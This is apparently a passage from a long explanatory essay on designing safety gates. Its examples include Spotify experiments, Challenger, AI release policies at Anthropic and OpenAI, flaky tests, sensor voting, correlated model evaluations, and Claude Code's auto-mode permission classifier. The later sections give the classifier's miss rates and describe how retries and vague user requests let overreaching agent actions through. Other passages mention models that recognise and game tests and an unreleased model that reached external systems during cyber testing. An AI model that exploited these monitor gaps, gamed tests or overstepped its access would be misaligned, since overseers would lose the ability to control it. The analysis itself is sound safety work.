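The researchers checked the rule on simulated experiments, each with five success metrics, five guardrails, two more deterioration metrics and two quality tests. They repeated each setting 100,000 times. The table gives the share of changes released when all the metrics were independent.

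| Simulated change | No correction | Significance levels only | Spotify's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves the success metrics, harms nothing | 26% | 32% | 86% |
| Has no effect | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Worsens every guardrail by the full margin | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without the power correction, the gate stopped at least about two-thirds of the changes it should have released. Its release rate for useless changes was an acceptable 5% only because it released few changes of any kind. When the guardrails moved closely together, and so blocked less often by chance, the uncorrected rule released 11% of useless changes, compared with 4.5% under Spotify's corrections. Harmful changes also got through more often when all the metrics moved together, but never more than 3.2% of the time, which supports leaving the guardrails' significance levels unchanged.

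Schultzberg and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a deterioration is not evidence that nothing got worse. Giving the success metrics non-inferiority tests too would be more rigorous, but they decided against it because somebody would have to set a margin for each metric, which would be hard for staff without statistical training. A deterioration test needs no setup and still detects large declines.

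They also report that teams hesitate to make a metric a guardrail when doing so would require too many users in the test. If a team leaves the metric out but still looks at it before deciding, the experiment's stated error rates no longer apply to the actual decision.

### The night before the Challenger launch

On January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, recommended against launching Challenger the next morning because they feared that cold would stop the boosters' rubber seals from working. The forecast was far below 53 °F (12 °C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. The worst leak had occurred on that flight, but another had occurred at 75 °F, so the engineers' evidence was weak. NASA managers challenged it, Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all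 seven people aboard. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, told the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when normally they had to prove that a launch was safe. The few flights on record could not prove either, so the burden of proof mattered a great deal.

### AI models whose dangers nobody can rule out

Developers of AI models face the same problem before a release, but their evidence is harder to interpret than a count of mistakes. Anthropic's policy on severe risks sets capability thresholds, and in 2025 it matched them with levels of safeguards. Until May of that year, the company had released all its models under the second level, ASL-2. The third, ASL-3, was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear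 weapons.

According to Anthropic, the stricter safeguards applied if a model reached a threshold, and also if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Release under ordinary safeguards therefore had a required-to-pass condition, which was a finding that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, met this condition. It could not reach a conclusion about Claude Opus 4, which was clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 at some tasks that Anthropic used as stand-ins for weapons work, but that did not show it could help someone build a weapon.

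Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the model was close enough to being dangerous that nobody could rule it out, though the company was not claiming to know that it was. Anthropic called the decision proactive, but by its own description of the rule, an inconclusive result seems to have been enough to require ASL-3.

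A mistake in this direction had fairly minor consequences. Anthropic released the model with more than 100 security controls against theft and with classifiers that blocked a narrow class of weapons-related material. If Opus 4 was harmless, these safeguards wasted some computing and security work and led to the occasional refusal of a legitimate question, and the company could remove them after further tests. A condition that blocked the model's release would have been much harder to defend on the same evidence.

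In July 2025, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. The company rated the agent's biological and chemical capability "High" as a precaution, which brought in stricter safeguards. That rating normally means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do so.

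Further testing of a later model confirmed the initial suspicion. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", a still higher rating, for cybersecurity. By September 1, after more evaluations, the company had concluded that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A gate that restricted models only on proof of danger would have treated Astra as an ordinary model for those 25 days. One case cannot show how often such caution is justified.

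### What Anthropic's policy requires in late 2026

The burden of proof in Anthropic's policy has shifted more than once. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified, and began to require "an affirmative case" that each model was far enough below the thresholds. It also dropped a fixed sixfold buffer below the thresholds, in effect a guard band, because evaluation methods were too immature to show how large the buffer should be.

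As models improved, it became harder to show that a danger was absent. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write an analysis of the risk that the model was pursuing its own goals. Anthropic wrote a report on sabotage risk anyway, so that less would depend on whether its judgment about the threshold was right.

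Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI, the original committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current version, 3.4, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which are required-to-pass conditions. For example, a developer whose models could help people with basic training produce biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

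Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, but it plans to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against the weapons risk. It must also publish a risk report every three to six months in which it explains whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

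The policy still contains commitments to delay. One applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment until it can make the strong argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. The argument is required to pass, but the check on the lead is blocking-only, because the commitment does not apply if Anthropic cannot tell how advanced its competitors are. The policy acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack this information and have to use its judgment. Anthropic also remains free to pause in other circumstances.

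A dispute over the AI research threshold shows how much the burden of proof matters when the evidence is close to the limit. One way to cross the threshold is for Anthropic to observe or expect AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely. In August 2026, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use on July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

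Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. On that evidence, a rule that applied stricter measures unless somebody could rule out a crossing would take effect immediately, while one that applied them only after somebody had shown a crossing would not.

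On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. Zinner points out that benchmark results show faster progress only after the research that produced it is over, so waiting for proof can make a safety decision too late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic has kept some of its forecasts confidential.

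### What OpenAI requires

In the April 2025 version of its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. According to The Decoder, models rated High need safeguards before release, and models rated Critical also need them during development. The safeguards are therefore a required-to-pass condition, but how much protection they give depends on what counts as sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because it gives too little detail about the level of assurance.

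In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, the company was preparing a new version and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal cyber tests.

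OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposed an earlier gate. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on their most advanced models. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of AI capability adds complexity, which makes it hard to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

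### The case against demanding proof

No number of clean trials can show that a system's failure rate is zero, so trials cannot prove that it is harmless. Like one of Spotify's guardrails, a required-to-pass condition needs only a stated limit and evidence that the system stays within it. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, 299 clean trials are enough to show this with 95% confidence.

The objection is more serious for rare catastrophes. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a terrorist build a working weapon. Developers must rely on substitute tasks and written arguments, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It also warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A model that behaves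 well only when it recognizes a test could complete any number of trials without a failure. It would get through either kind of gate, as the faulty track circuit in Washington would.

Demanding proof also holds back systems that are good enough. In the branch example, the required-to-pass gate with 299 trials stopped 26% of agents whose failure rate was a tenth of the limit and 78% of those at half the limit. More trials would reduce those figures, but they cost money and delay the agent for people who would benefit from it. Another way to reduce the harm is to respond to a missing proof with something milder than a block, as when Anthropic released Opus 4 with more safeguards.

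Anthropic cited competition as its reason for weakening its commitments. It argues that if one developer pauses to add safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. That is a reason for one company not to bind itself alone, but it does not make the missing evidence less important. Anthropic also says that the best arrangement is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. The competition argument also depends on predicting what competitors will do, and a company that wants to release a model has an interest in believing that they will not wait.

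Developers largely control how much testing they do, which is the main reason to accept the drawbacks of a required-to-pass condition. Under a blocking-only condition, a developer that wants to release a model gains little from running another test, because it might turn up a reason to stop. A required-to-pass condition prevents the developer from releasing the model untested. The developer may still choose easy tests, so someone else has to review its choices. But if critics have to prove harm instead, the people with the least access to the model must find the evidence.

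## Several checks in one gate

Most gates run more than one check. A gate on branch deletions might check what the user asked for, whether the team has merged the branch, and when someone last worked on it. The gate's error rates depend on how it combines the results and on whether the checks tend to be wrong about the same actions.

### Independent checks

Suppose a gate has k checks. On an acceptable action, each check wrongly returns fail with probability η (eta) and gives no answer with probability u, so it passes with probability 1 − η − u. If the checks err independently, these probabilities multiply. When every check has to pass, the action proceeds with probability (1 − η − u)^k. When every condition is blocking-only, only a fail stops the action, so it proceeds with probability (1 − η)^k. The false block rates are therefore:

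- All required-to-pass: 1 − (1 − η − u)^k
- All blocking-only: 1 − (1 − η)^k

Suppose a gate has ten checks, and each wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable actions (η) and fails to return a result 2% of the time (u). A required-to-pass gate then stops 26% of acceptable actions, while a blocking-only gate stops 10%. False blocks accumulate in the same way across Spotify's guardrail tests.

For misses, let m be the probability that a check passes an unacceptable action, and suppose it gives no answer as often as before. The action gets through a required-to-pass gate only if every check wrongly passes it, and through a blocking-only gate if every check either wrongly passes it or gives no answer:

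- All required-to-pass: m^k
- All blocking-only: (m + u)^k

The table uses the same η and u, with m = 20%.

| Checks | False blocks, required-to-pass | False blocks, blocking-only | Misses, required-to-pass | Misses, blocking-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1% | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.0% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 14% | 4.9% | 0.03% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 9.6% | 0.00001% | 0.00003% |

Extra checks reduce misses and add false blocks under both rules. On these figures, blocking-only looks like the better choice, because with ten checks it avoids most of the false blocks that required-to-pass produces and lets through only about one more bad action in six million.

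That conclusion depends on the missing answers being independent. If all ten checks run on one server that is down 2% of the time, they all fail to return answers at the same time. The blocking-only gate admits everything during an outage, so its miss rate cannot fall below 2% however many checks the team adds. The required-to-pass gate's false block rate drops to about 11%, because ten separate chances of a missing answer have become one. A team could get most of the benefits of both gates by making one check required-to-pass and leaving the other nine blocking-only, because the missing answer from that one check would stop every action during an outage.

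### Flaky tests

False blocks are unusually easy to measure in software testing, because a team can rerun a test on the same code. A test that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on identical code is called flaky. If every test must pass before a change goes ahead, a flaky failure can block good code.

Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that about 1.5% of Google's test runs gave a flaky result. An average project had to pass all of its roughly 1,000 tests before a release, and about 15 of them would fail even if the code was correct. If those failures were independent, a faultless release would have less than a one in three million chance of passing on the first try.

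Google's programmers could rerun failing tests, or mark a test as flaky so that it counted as failed only after three failures in a row. If runs are independent, marking tests as flaky would cut the chance of a false block across all 1,000 tests to about 0.3%. But it also weakens the tests, because a bug that makes a program fail half the time would produce three failures in a row only one time in eight. Even a bug that causes a failure every time takes longer to find, since three runs of a 15-minute test take 45 minutes.

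False blocks also caused misses at Google because people learned to ignore failures. About 84% of the cases where a passing test started to fail involved a flaky test, and Micco says it was quite common to ignore real failures in such tests.

More recent measurements vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Systematic Detection of Energy Regressions in Software Version Histories* (2026) found intermittent test failures in 7 of 2,162 commits (saved sets of code changes), or 0.32%. The commits had already passed an initial check, which probably removed some of the flakiest, but one of the seven still failed 5 of its 30 runs. Before GitHub introduced a system for managing flaky tests, about 9% of commits in its main codebase had at least one false failure, according to its *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020).

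The largest recent count is in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026), which covers 4.9 million builds, or automated runs, from 1,960 Java projects between September 2023 and August 2024. Developers reran 52,610 of these builds, excluding those that had only been waiting for a person's approval, and 68% of the rerun builds contained a job that both failed and succeeded on the same code. Developers presumably reran the builds they found suspicious, so the 68% figure can't be applied to all failures. The flaky builds were 0.7% of the total, but the true share is probably higher because flaky builds that nobody reran were not counted.

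Flaky tests caused 65% of the flaky failures in that study, network problems 16%, and trouble obtaining other software that the build needed 6%. A network fault that keeps a test from running leaves the gate without an answer, but it shows up as a failure. Some of what software teams measure as η is therefore u, and a blocking-only gate that uses only the final status will stop good changes because of it. A few of the failures were correct. In one small category, 16 of the 35 cases that Ge and Zhang examined involved changes that broke a project rule, for example by lacking a required label or approval.

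Reruns also take time. Half of the rerun builds took more than two hours to reach a final result, compared with about two minutes for a typical build that nobody reran. Atlassian's *Taming Test Flakiness* attributes about 15% of failures in the server code of Jira, its project-tracking product, to flaky tests, and estimates that the resulting reruns waste over 150,000 developer hours a year.

A team cannot assume that another team's value of η applies to its own setup. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) reran 137 tests that an earlier study had found flaky, and only 62 were flaky on the new hardware.

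False failures are not independent either. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing projects that share many tests. It found 1,535 tests that were flaky in more than one project, and the problem affected 55% of the projects. One test accounted for 201 false failures and was flaky in 16 projects, possibly because software they all relied on had changed. The formulas for independent checks would treat those failures as unrelated.

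### Voting

A gate can allow an action even when one check fails. Industrial plants often use voting among several sensors to decide whether to shut equipment down. Under "two-of-three" voting, the plant stops if at least two of its three sensors signal a shutdown. Here the action is continuing to run the plant, so a needless stop is a false block and a failure to stop when necessary is a miss.

The same arrangements work for software checks. If each check always returns a result, has a false block rate η and a miss rate m, and makes errors independently of the other checks, the rates for the whole gate are as follows. The percentages use the branch check from the first section, with η = 2% and m = 20%.

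| Fails needed to stop | False blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | η = 2% | m = 20% |
| One of two | 1 − (1 − η)² = 4.0% | m² = 4.0% |
| Two of two | η² = 0.04% | 1 − (1 − m)² = 36% |
| Two of three | 3η² − 2η³ = 0.12% | 3m² − 2m³ = 10% |

Under a one-of-two rule, either check can block the action. Under a two-of-two rule, the action is blocked only if it fails both checks, so the figures match those for an agent that gets a second try. A two-of-three rule makes both kinds of error rarer than a single check does, as long as the single check's error rates are both below one half.

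*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains how to count the faults each arrangement can survive. If M of N sensors must call for a stop, the plant can still stop with up to N − M sensors stuck, and it keeps running with up to M − 1 false alarms. The two limits add up to N − 1. An arrangement of two sensors can therefore survive either one stuck sensor or one false alarm, and surviving one of each takes three sensors.

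Needless stops can be dangerous as well as expensive. Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, and every restart is another chance for human error. In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that goes off while someone is driving.

Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018) quantifies these trade-offs for a typical sensor. In the next table, the two columns headed "independent" show its figures after conversion, assuming its rates are hourly. The other two show the results of Ye's formulas for the same sensor, assuming 15% of its failures have a cause that disables all the sensors at once.

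| Votes needed to stop | Fails when needed, independent | Needless stop, independent | Fails when needed, 15% shared | Needless stop, 15% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 3.3% | Every 25 years | 3.3% | Every 25 years |
| One of two | 0.14% | Every 13 years | 0.60% | Every 13 years |
| Two of two | 6.6% | Every 39,000 years | 6.6% | Every 170 years |
| Two of three | 0.43% | Every 13,000 years | 0.81% | Every 170 years |

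The 0.14% figure for one-of-two is a third higher than 3.3% squared, even though the sensors fail independently. This is because technicians test both sensors at the same time, so the chance that each is broken peaks at the same time, just before the next test.

Shared causes have a much larger effect. They make one-of-two about four times as likely to fail when needed and raise the rate of needless stops under two-of-three from once in 13,000 years to once in 170. The 15% comes from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. It suggests shares of 11% to 20% for different kinds of equipment, where engineers had previously assumed 5% to 7%. These figures are for hidden failures, though, and the share for needless stops may differ. Lundteigen and Rausand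 point out that a jammed actuator can keep a valve from closing when it should but cannot make it close too early.

Voting also needs a rule for a sensor that gives no result. Some nuclear reactors have four protection channels, any two of which can shut the reactor down. A channel cannot vote while technicians are testing it. According to Curtiss-Wright's *Reactor Protection System (RPS) Testing* (2023), some plants count that channel as a vote to shut down, so one vote from the other three is enough. Others bypass it, so shutdown takes two votes from the remaining three. The first approach treats a missing result as a required-to-pass condition would, and the second treats it as a blocking-only condition would.

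Suppose each remaining channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency. Counting the silent channel as a vote to stop gives a 3% chance of a needless shutdown and a one-in-a-million chance of missing an emergency. Bypassing it makes both chances 0.03%. Curtiss-Wright, which sells equipment for testing in bypass, says many plants now use that method and the US regulator allows it for a limited time because the added risk is very small.

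### How many tests should an AI model have to pass?

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) works out how correlated test errors affect a gate that decides which AI models to release. A developer has 10 acceptable candidate models and 1,000 unacceptable ones. Each test passes an unacceptable model 30% of the time and fails an acceptable one 5% of the time. The gate releases every model that passes at least r of k tests.

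Pollanen judges the gate by the share of acceptable models it keeps, σ (sigma), and by its precision, the share of released models that are acceptable. If q is the share of unacceptable models that get through:

precision = 10σ / (10σ + 1,000q)

To reach 99% precision, the gate must be about 9,900 times as likely to release an acceptable model as an unacceptable one. If the tests are independent and a model has to pass them all, eight tests are just enough, while seven would give only 97% precision. An unacceptable model passes all eight with probability 0.3^8, or about 0.007%, and an acceptable one with probability 0.95^8, or 66%. The developer can expect to release 6.6 acceptable models and 0.07 unacceptable ones.

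To let the tests err together, Pollanen gives each model a hidden trait, θ (theta). For an unacceptable model, θ represents how well its flaw escapes this set of tests, and for an acceptable one, how clearly the tests recognize its quality. The model's score on each test is:

score = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε

Here ε (epsilon) is random noise, drawn anew for each test, while θ stays the same across tests. Both come from the standard normal distribution. The correlation between a model's scores on any two tests is ρ (rho). At ρ = 0 the trait has no effect, and near ρ = 1 the tests are almost copies of one another. A model passes a test if it scores above a cut-off, which is 0.52 for unacceptable models and −1.64 for acceptable ones. These cut-offs keep the pass rates at 30% and 95%, respectively, for any value of ρ.

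Correlation between test results doesn't change the average pass rate, but it makes the rate vary more from model to model. At ρ = 0.5, an unacceptable model with θ = 2 passes each test about 90% of the time. About 1 in 44 unacceptable models has a θ at least that high, so about 23 in a pool of 1,000 unacceptable models would pass each test about 90% of the time or more. Pollanen calculates the chance of at least r passes for each value of θ, then averages over all values to find the chance that a model clears the gate.

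The table shows how many tests a model must pass, with no failures allowed, for the gate to reach 99% precision.

| Correlation (ρ) | Tests needed | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Pollanen proves that requiring more passes always raises precision if ρ is the same for acceptable and unacceptable models. With independent tests, each pass multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 0.95/0.30, or about 3, and each failure divides them by 0.70/0.05, or 14. The models that barely clear the gate are therefore the least likely of those released to be acceptable, and raising r removes them. With correlated tests, more passes are evidence of a higher underlying pass rate, and models with higher rates are more likely to be acceptable. If ρ differs between the two kinds of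 model, a stricter gate can be less precise.

As tests are added, the share of good models kept falls towards zero for the same reason that false blocks rose in the first formulas, which is that each test is another chance to fail. If each of k independent tests passes 95% of good models, the share kept is 0.95^k. Correlation slows the loss, because a good model that passes some tests is likely to pass the others. But even the best model has some chance of failing each test, so a long enough list of tests rejects nearly all good models.

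Requiring every test to pass gives the highest precision, but Pollanen recommends choosing the most lenient gate that meets the precision target, and saying so when no gate does. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes gives 99.6% precision and keeps almost every good model, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. If the tests are correlated at ρ = 0.1, a model has to pass 19 of 20 to meet the target, and the gate keeps 74% of good models. At ρ = 0.3, no gate with 10, 20 or 40 tests meets the target, and a gate with 80 tests meets it only by requiring all 80 passes.

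### 500 checkpoints and 12 benchmarks

In Pollanen's worked case, a team has 500 checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) and expects 10 of them to be good enough to deploy. It has 12 benchmarks with the same error rates as before. The team never measured the correlation between the benchmarks, ρ, and assumes it is 0.2. The table shows the expected results if ρ is 0.2, as the team assumes, and if it is actually 0.4.

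| Passes required | Good released (ρ = 0.2) | Bad released (ρ = 0.2) | Precision (ρ = 0.2) | Bad released (ρ = 0.4) | Precision (ρ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 57% | 25.7 | 27% |
| 11 of 12 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 79% | 12.8 | 40% |
| 12 of 12 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 94% | 4.3 | 62% |

Even the strictest gate misses the 99% target. Requiring 11 passes instead of 12 lowers precision by 15 percentage points, but misjudging the correlation lowers it by 32. The team would need 22 benchmarks in total to reach 99% if ρ is 0.2, and 216 if ρ is 0.4.

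Pollanen calculated all of these figures from assumed error rates and did not measure any real release process. In the model, every test also has the same error rates and a single shared cause of mistakes, whereas real benchmarks probably fall into groups that fail together. Public leaderboards cannot supply the real values, because they do not show which models were truly acceptable. Test scores can also be more correlated than the tests' mistakes, because strong models do better than weak ones on every test at once.

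A developer can avoid the assumptions by testing the gate on models whose quality it already knows, but it would need a great many of them. To compare 20 possible gates and have 95% confidence in 99% precision, it needs about 221,000 unacceptable models, and the gate must block every one. This assumes the gate passes at least 30% of good models. The number is so large mainly because few candidates are good. If acceptable and unacceptable models were equally common, about 2,200 would be enough, which is still far more than most developers could label.

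Pollanen's tests always return pass or fail, but missing results are easy to add to the model. Suppose each test independently has a 2% chance of returning no result. Under either condition, eight tests then fall just short of 99% precision and nine reach it. With nine tests, the required-to-pass gate keeps 52% of the good models and the blocking-only gate keeps 63%. If all the tests instead return no result at the same time in 2% of cases, the blocking-only gate releases about 20 of the 1,000 unacceptable models along with about 6 good ones, and its precision falls to roughly a quarter.

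### Requirements that cannot compensate for each other

Allowing a model to fail some tests makes sense only if all the tests estimate the same thing. Pollanen says that mandatory requirements belong in separate checks that must all pass. For the branch gate, a merge record and the date of the last change both help show whether anyone still needs the branch, so strong evidence from one can make up for weak evidence from the other. But even strong evidence that the branch is abandoned doesn't show that the user is allowed to delete it.

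When all checks are combined into one score, a high total can hide a failed requirement. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Object Validation*, describes an AI system that assembled research packages. One package received a 100-point rating even though it had four gaps and contained no completed dossiers. Liu proposes accepting a package only if it passes every mandatory check and its quality score reaches a threshold. Liu has not yet measured how many good packages the wider set of checks would block.

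The formula m^k for misses does not apply to separate requirements, because it assumes that every check can catch the same fault. If an action breaks only one of ten rules, only one check tests for that fault, and the other nine can stop the action only by false alarm. With the figures from the start of this section, ten required-to-pass checks on ten different rules wrongly stop 26% of acceptable actions and still miss 15% of those that break one rule. The relevant check alone would miss 20%, and the drop to 15% comes entirely from false alarms by the other nine.

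A designer can use voting within each requirement and still insist that every requirement be met. Suppose there are ten requirements, and each check always answers, with a 2% false block rate and a 20% miss rate. With one check per requirement, the gate stops 18% of acceptable actions. With three checks per requirement and two-of-three voting, it stops about 1%, and the chance of missing a given violation falls from 20% to 10%. This takes 30 checks instead of 10, and the three checks for each requirement have to make different mistakes.

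## Permission checks for coding agents

Claude Code used to ask its user to approve most commands. This gate was required-to-pass, because the agent had to wait for the user's approval before running them. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, hands most of those approvals to a classifier, a language model that evaluates proposed actions. Auto mode uses both blocking-only and required-to-pass conditions, and lets some actions through without any check.

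### What auto mode checks

Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, gives a fixed order in which the first matching step decides. With a few exceptions, the steps are:

1. If the user or an administrator has written a rule for the action, Claude Code follows it. A rule can allow the action, forbid it or require the user's approval.
2. Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit the ones in its working directory, apart from some protected files.
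3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

The classifier's hard block rules, such as the one against sending code or secrets outside the organization, stop an action regardless of what the user has said. Soft block rules cover actions such as production releases and force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history on the server. A listed exception can override a soft rule, and so can a user request that describes the exact action. According to Anthropic, a request to "force-push this branch" authorizes a force-push, but a request to "clean up the repo" does not.

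The table shows what each part does when it has no clear answer.

| Part of auto mode | With no clear answer | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| File reads and edits inside the project | Nothing checks the action | None |
| Block rules | No rule clearly matches, so the action proceeds | Blocking-only |
| Exceptions and user authorization | Neither clearly applies, so the block stands | Required-to-pass |
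| The classifier's reply as a whole | No usable verdict, so the action stops | Required-to-pass |
| Review of a helper agent's finished work | The main agent receives the work with a warning | Advisory |

In the earlier example, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent's command would delete remote branches. The classifier should block this command because it matches a soft rule against destructive actions and the user never mentioned remote branches. The classifier should block a command only when there is evidence of danger, and then lift the block only if there is evidence that the user consented.

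The March description sounds stricter because it treats any step the agent decides on its own as unauthorized unless the user has approved it. In Anthropic's current order of rules, though, a lack of authorization seems to stop an action only if a block rule also matches.

Individual block rules also differ in how they treat missing facts. The rule on uploads is blocking-only about whether a code repository is public, so the classifier doesn't block an upload just because it cannot determine this. The rule on deleting whole folders is required-to-pass, so if the classifier cannot determine which folder a command deletes, it blocks the command until the agent or the user gives the exact location.

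Claude Code denies the action if the classifier's reply is unreadable or a separate safety system prevents the classifier from answering. The airline gates described earlier instead allowed a call when they crashed.

### Two stages

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no without reasoning, and its instructions favor blocking. If it flags an action, the model evaluates the same evidence again, this time with reasoning. The gate blocks the action only if this slower review also flags it, as in two-of-two voting.

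The slower review receives only the actions that the fast filter blocks, so it can only turn blocks into approvals. Each block it overturns either corrects a false block or allows an action that should have been blocked, and Anthropic measured both effects.

| | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 invented data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
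| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review overturned about 95% of the fast filter's false alarms and 11% of its correct alarms on real overreaching actions. That is a good trade if false blocks are common and misses do limited harm, but not for an action such as deleting a production database.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 actions, nine of which the classifier missed. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward. Overreaching actions that nobody noticed are missing from the sample, and the classifier may do worse on those.

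In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly accepted something the user had said as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as consent to force-push, which the request did not mention. The block rule had worked, but the authorization test had returned a false pass. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

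### How many blocks are correct

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier is out of bounds. Among 100,000 such actions, 100 are out of bounds, and the gate blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the other 99,900, or about 400. Only 83 of its 483 blocks, about 17%, are correct.

| Out-of-bounds actions | Correct blocks per 100,000 actions | Misses | False blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
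|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

With the fast filter alone and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the gate would block about 8,600 actions, only 93 of them correctly. Adding the slower review would make each block much more likely to be correct, but the gate would miss about ten more actions that it should block.

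At the published error rates, half of the blocks would be correct if about 1 action in 210 were out of bounds. Anthropic's March post does not give how often actions are actually out of bounds, so a user cannot tell how likely a block is to be correct.

Even a small false block rate makes a false block likely over a long session. If false blocks are independent, a session with 25 classified actions has about a 10% chance of at least one, and a session with 200 has a 55% chance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block. It presents this as evidence that the gate is effective without slowing legitimate tasks. But false blocks alone could produce that figure if a typical session had about 26 classified actions.

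### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. Anthropic says a false block therefore usually leads to just one retry. If every false block ended the session, a 0.4% false-block rate would make long tasks impractical.

Retries also give an out-of-bounds action more chances to get through. If the miss rate is 17% and attempts are independent, at least one of three versions of the same action would get through 43% of the time. To limit this, auto mode pauses after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

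If false blocks were independent, an acceptable task would almost never reach either limit. The chance of three in a row would be about 6 in 100 million, and reaching 20 in total would take about 5,000 classified actions on average. In practice, false blocks come in groups. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, if a company has not listed its internal storage server as trusted, the classifier may block every upload to it.

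In March, a session with no user to ask ended when it reached one of the limits. Under the current documentation, the blocked action still does not run, but the agent keeps working. An overnight task can now continue after a series of false blocks, but the limits no longer cap how many times an unattended agent can attempt blocked actions.

### Compared with a person

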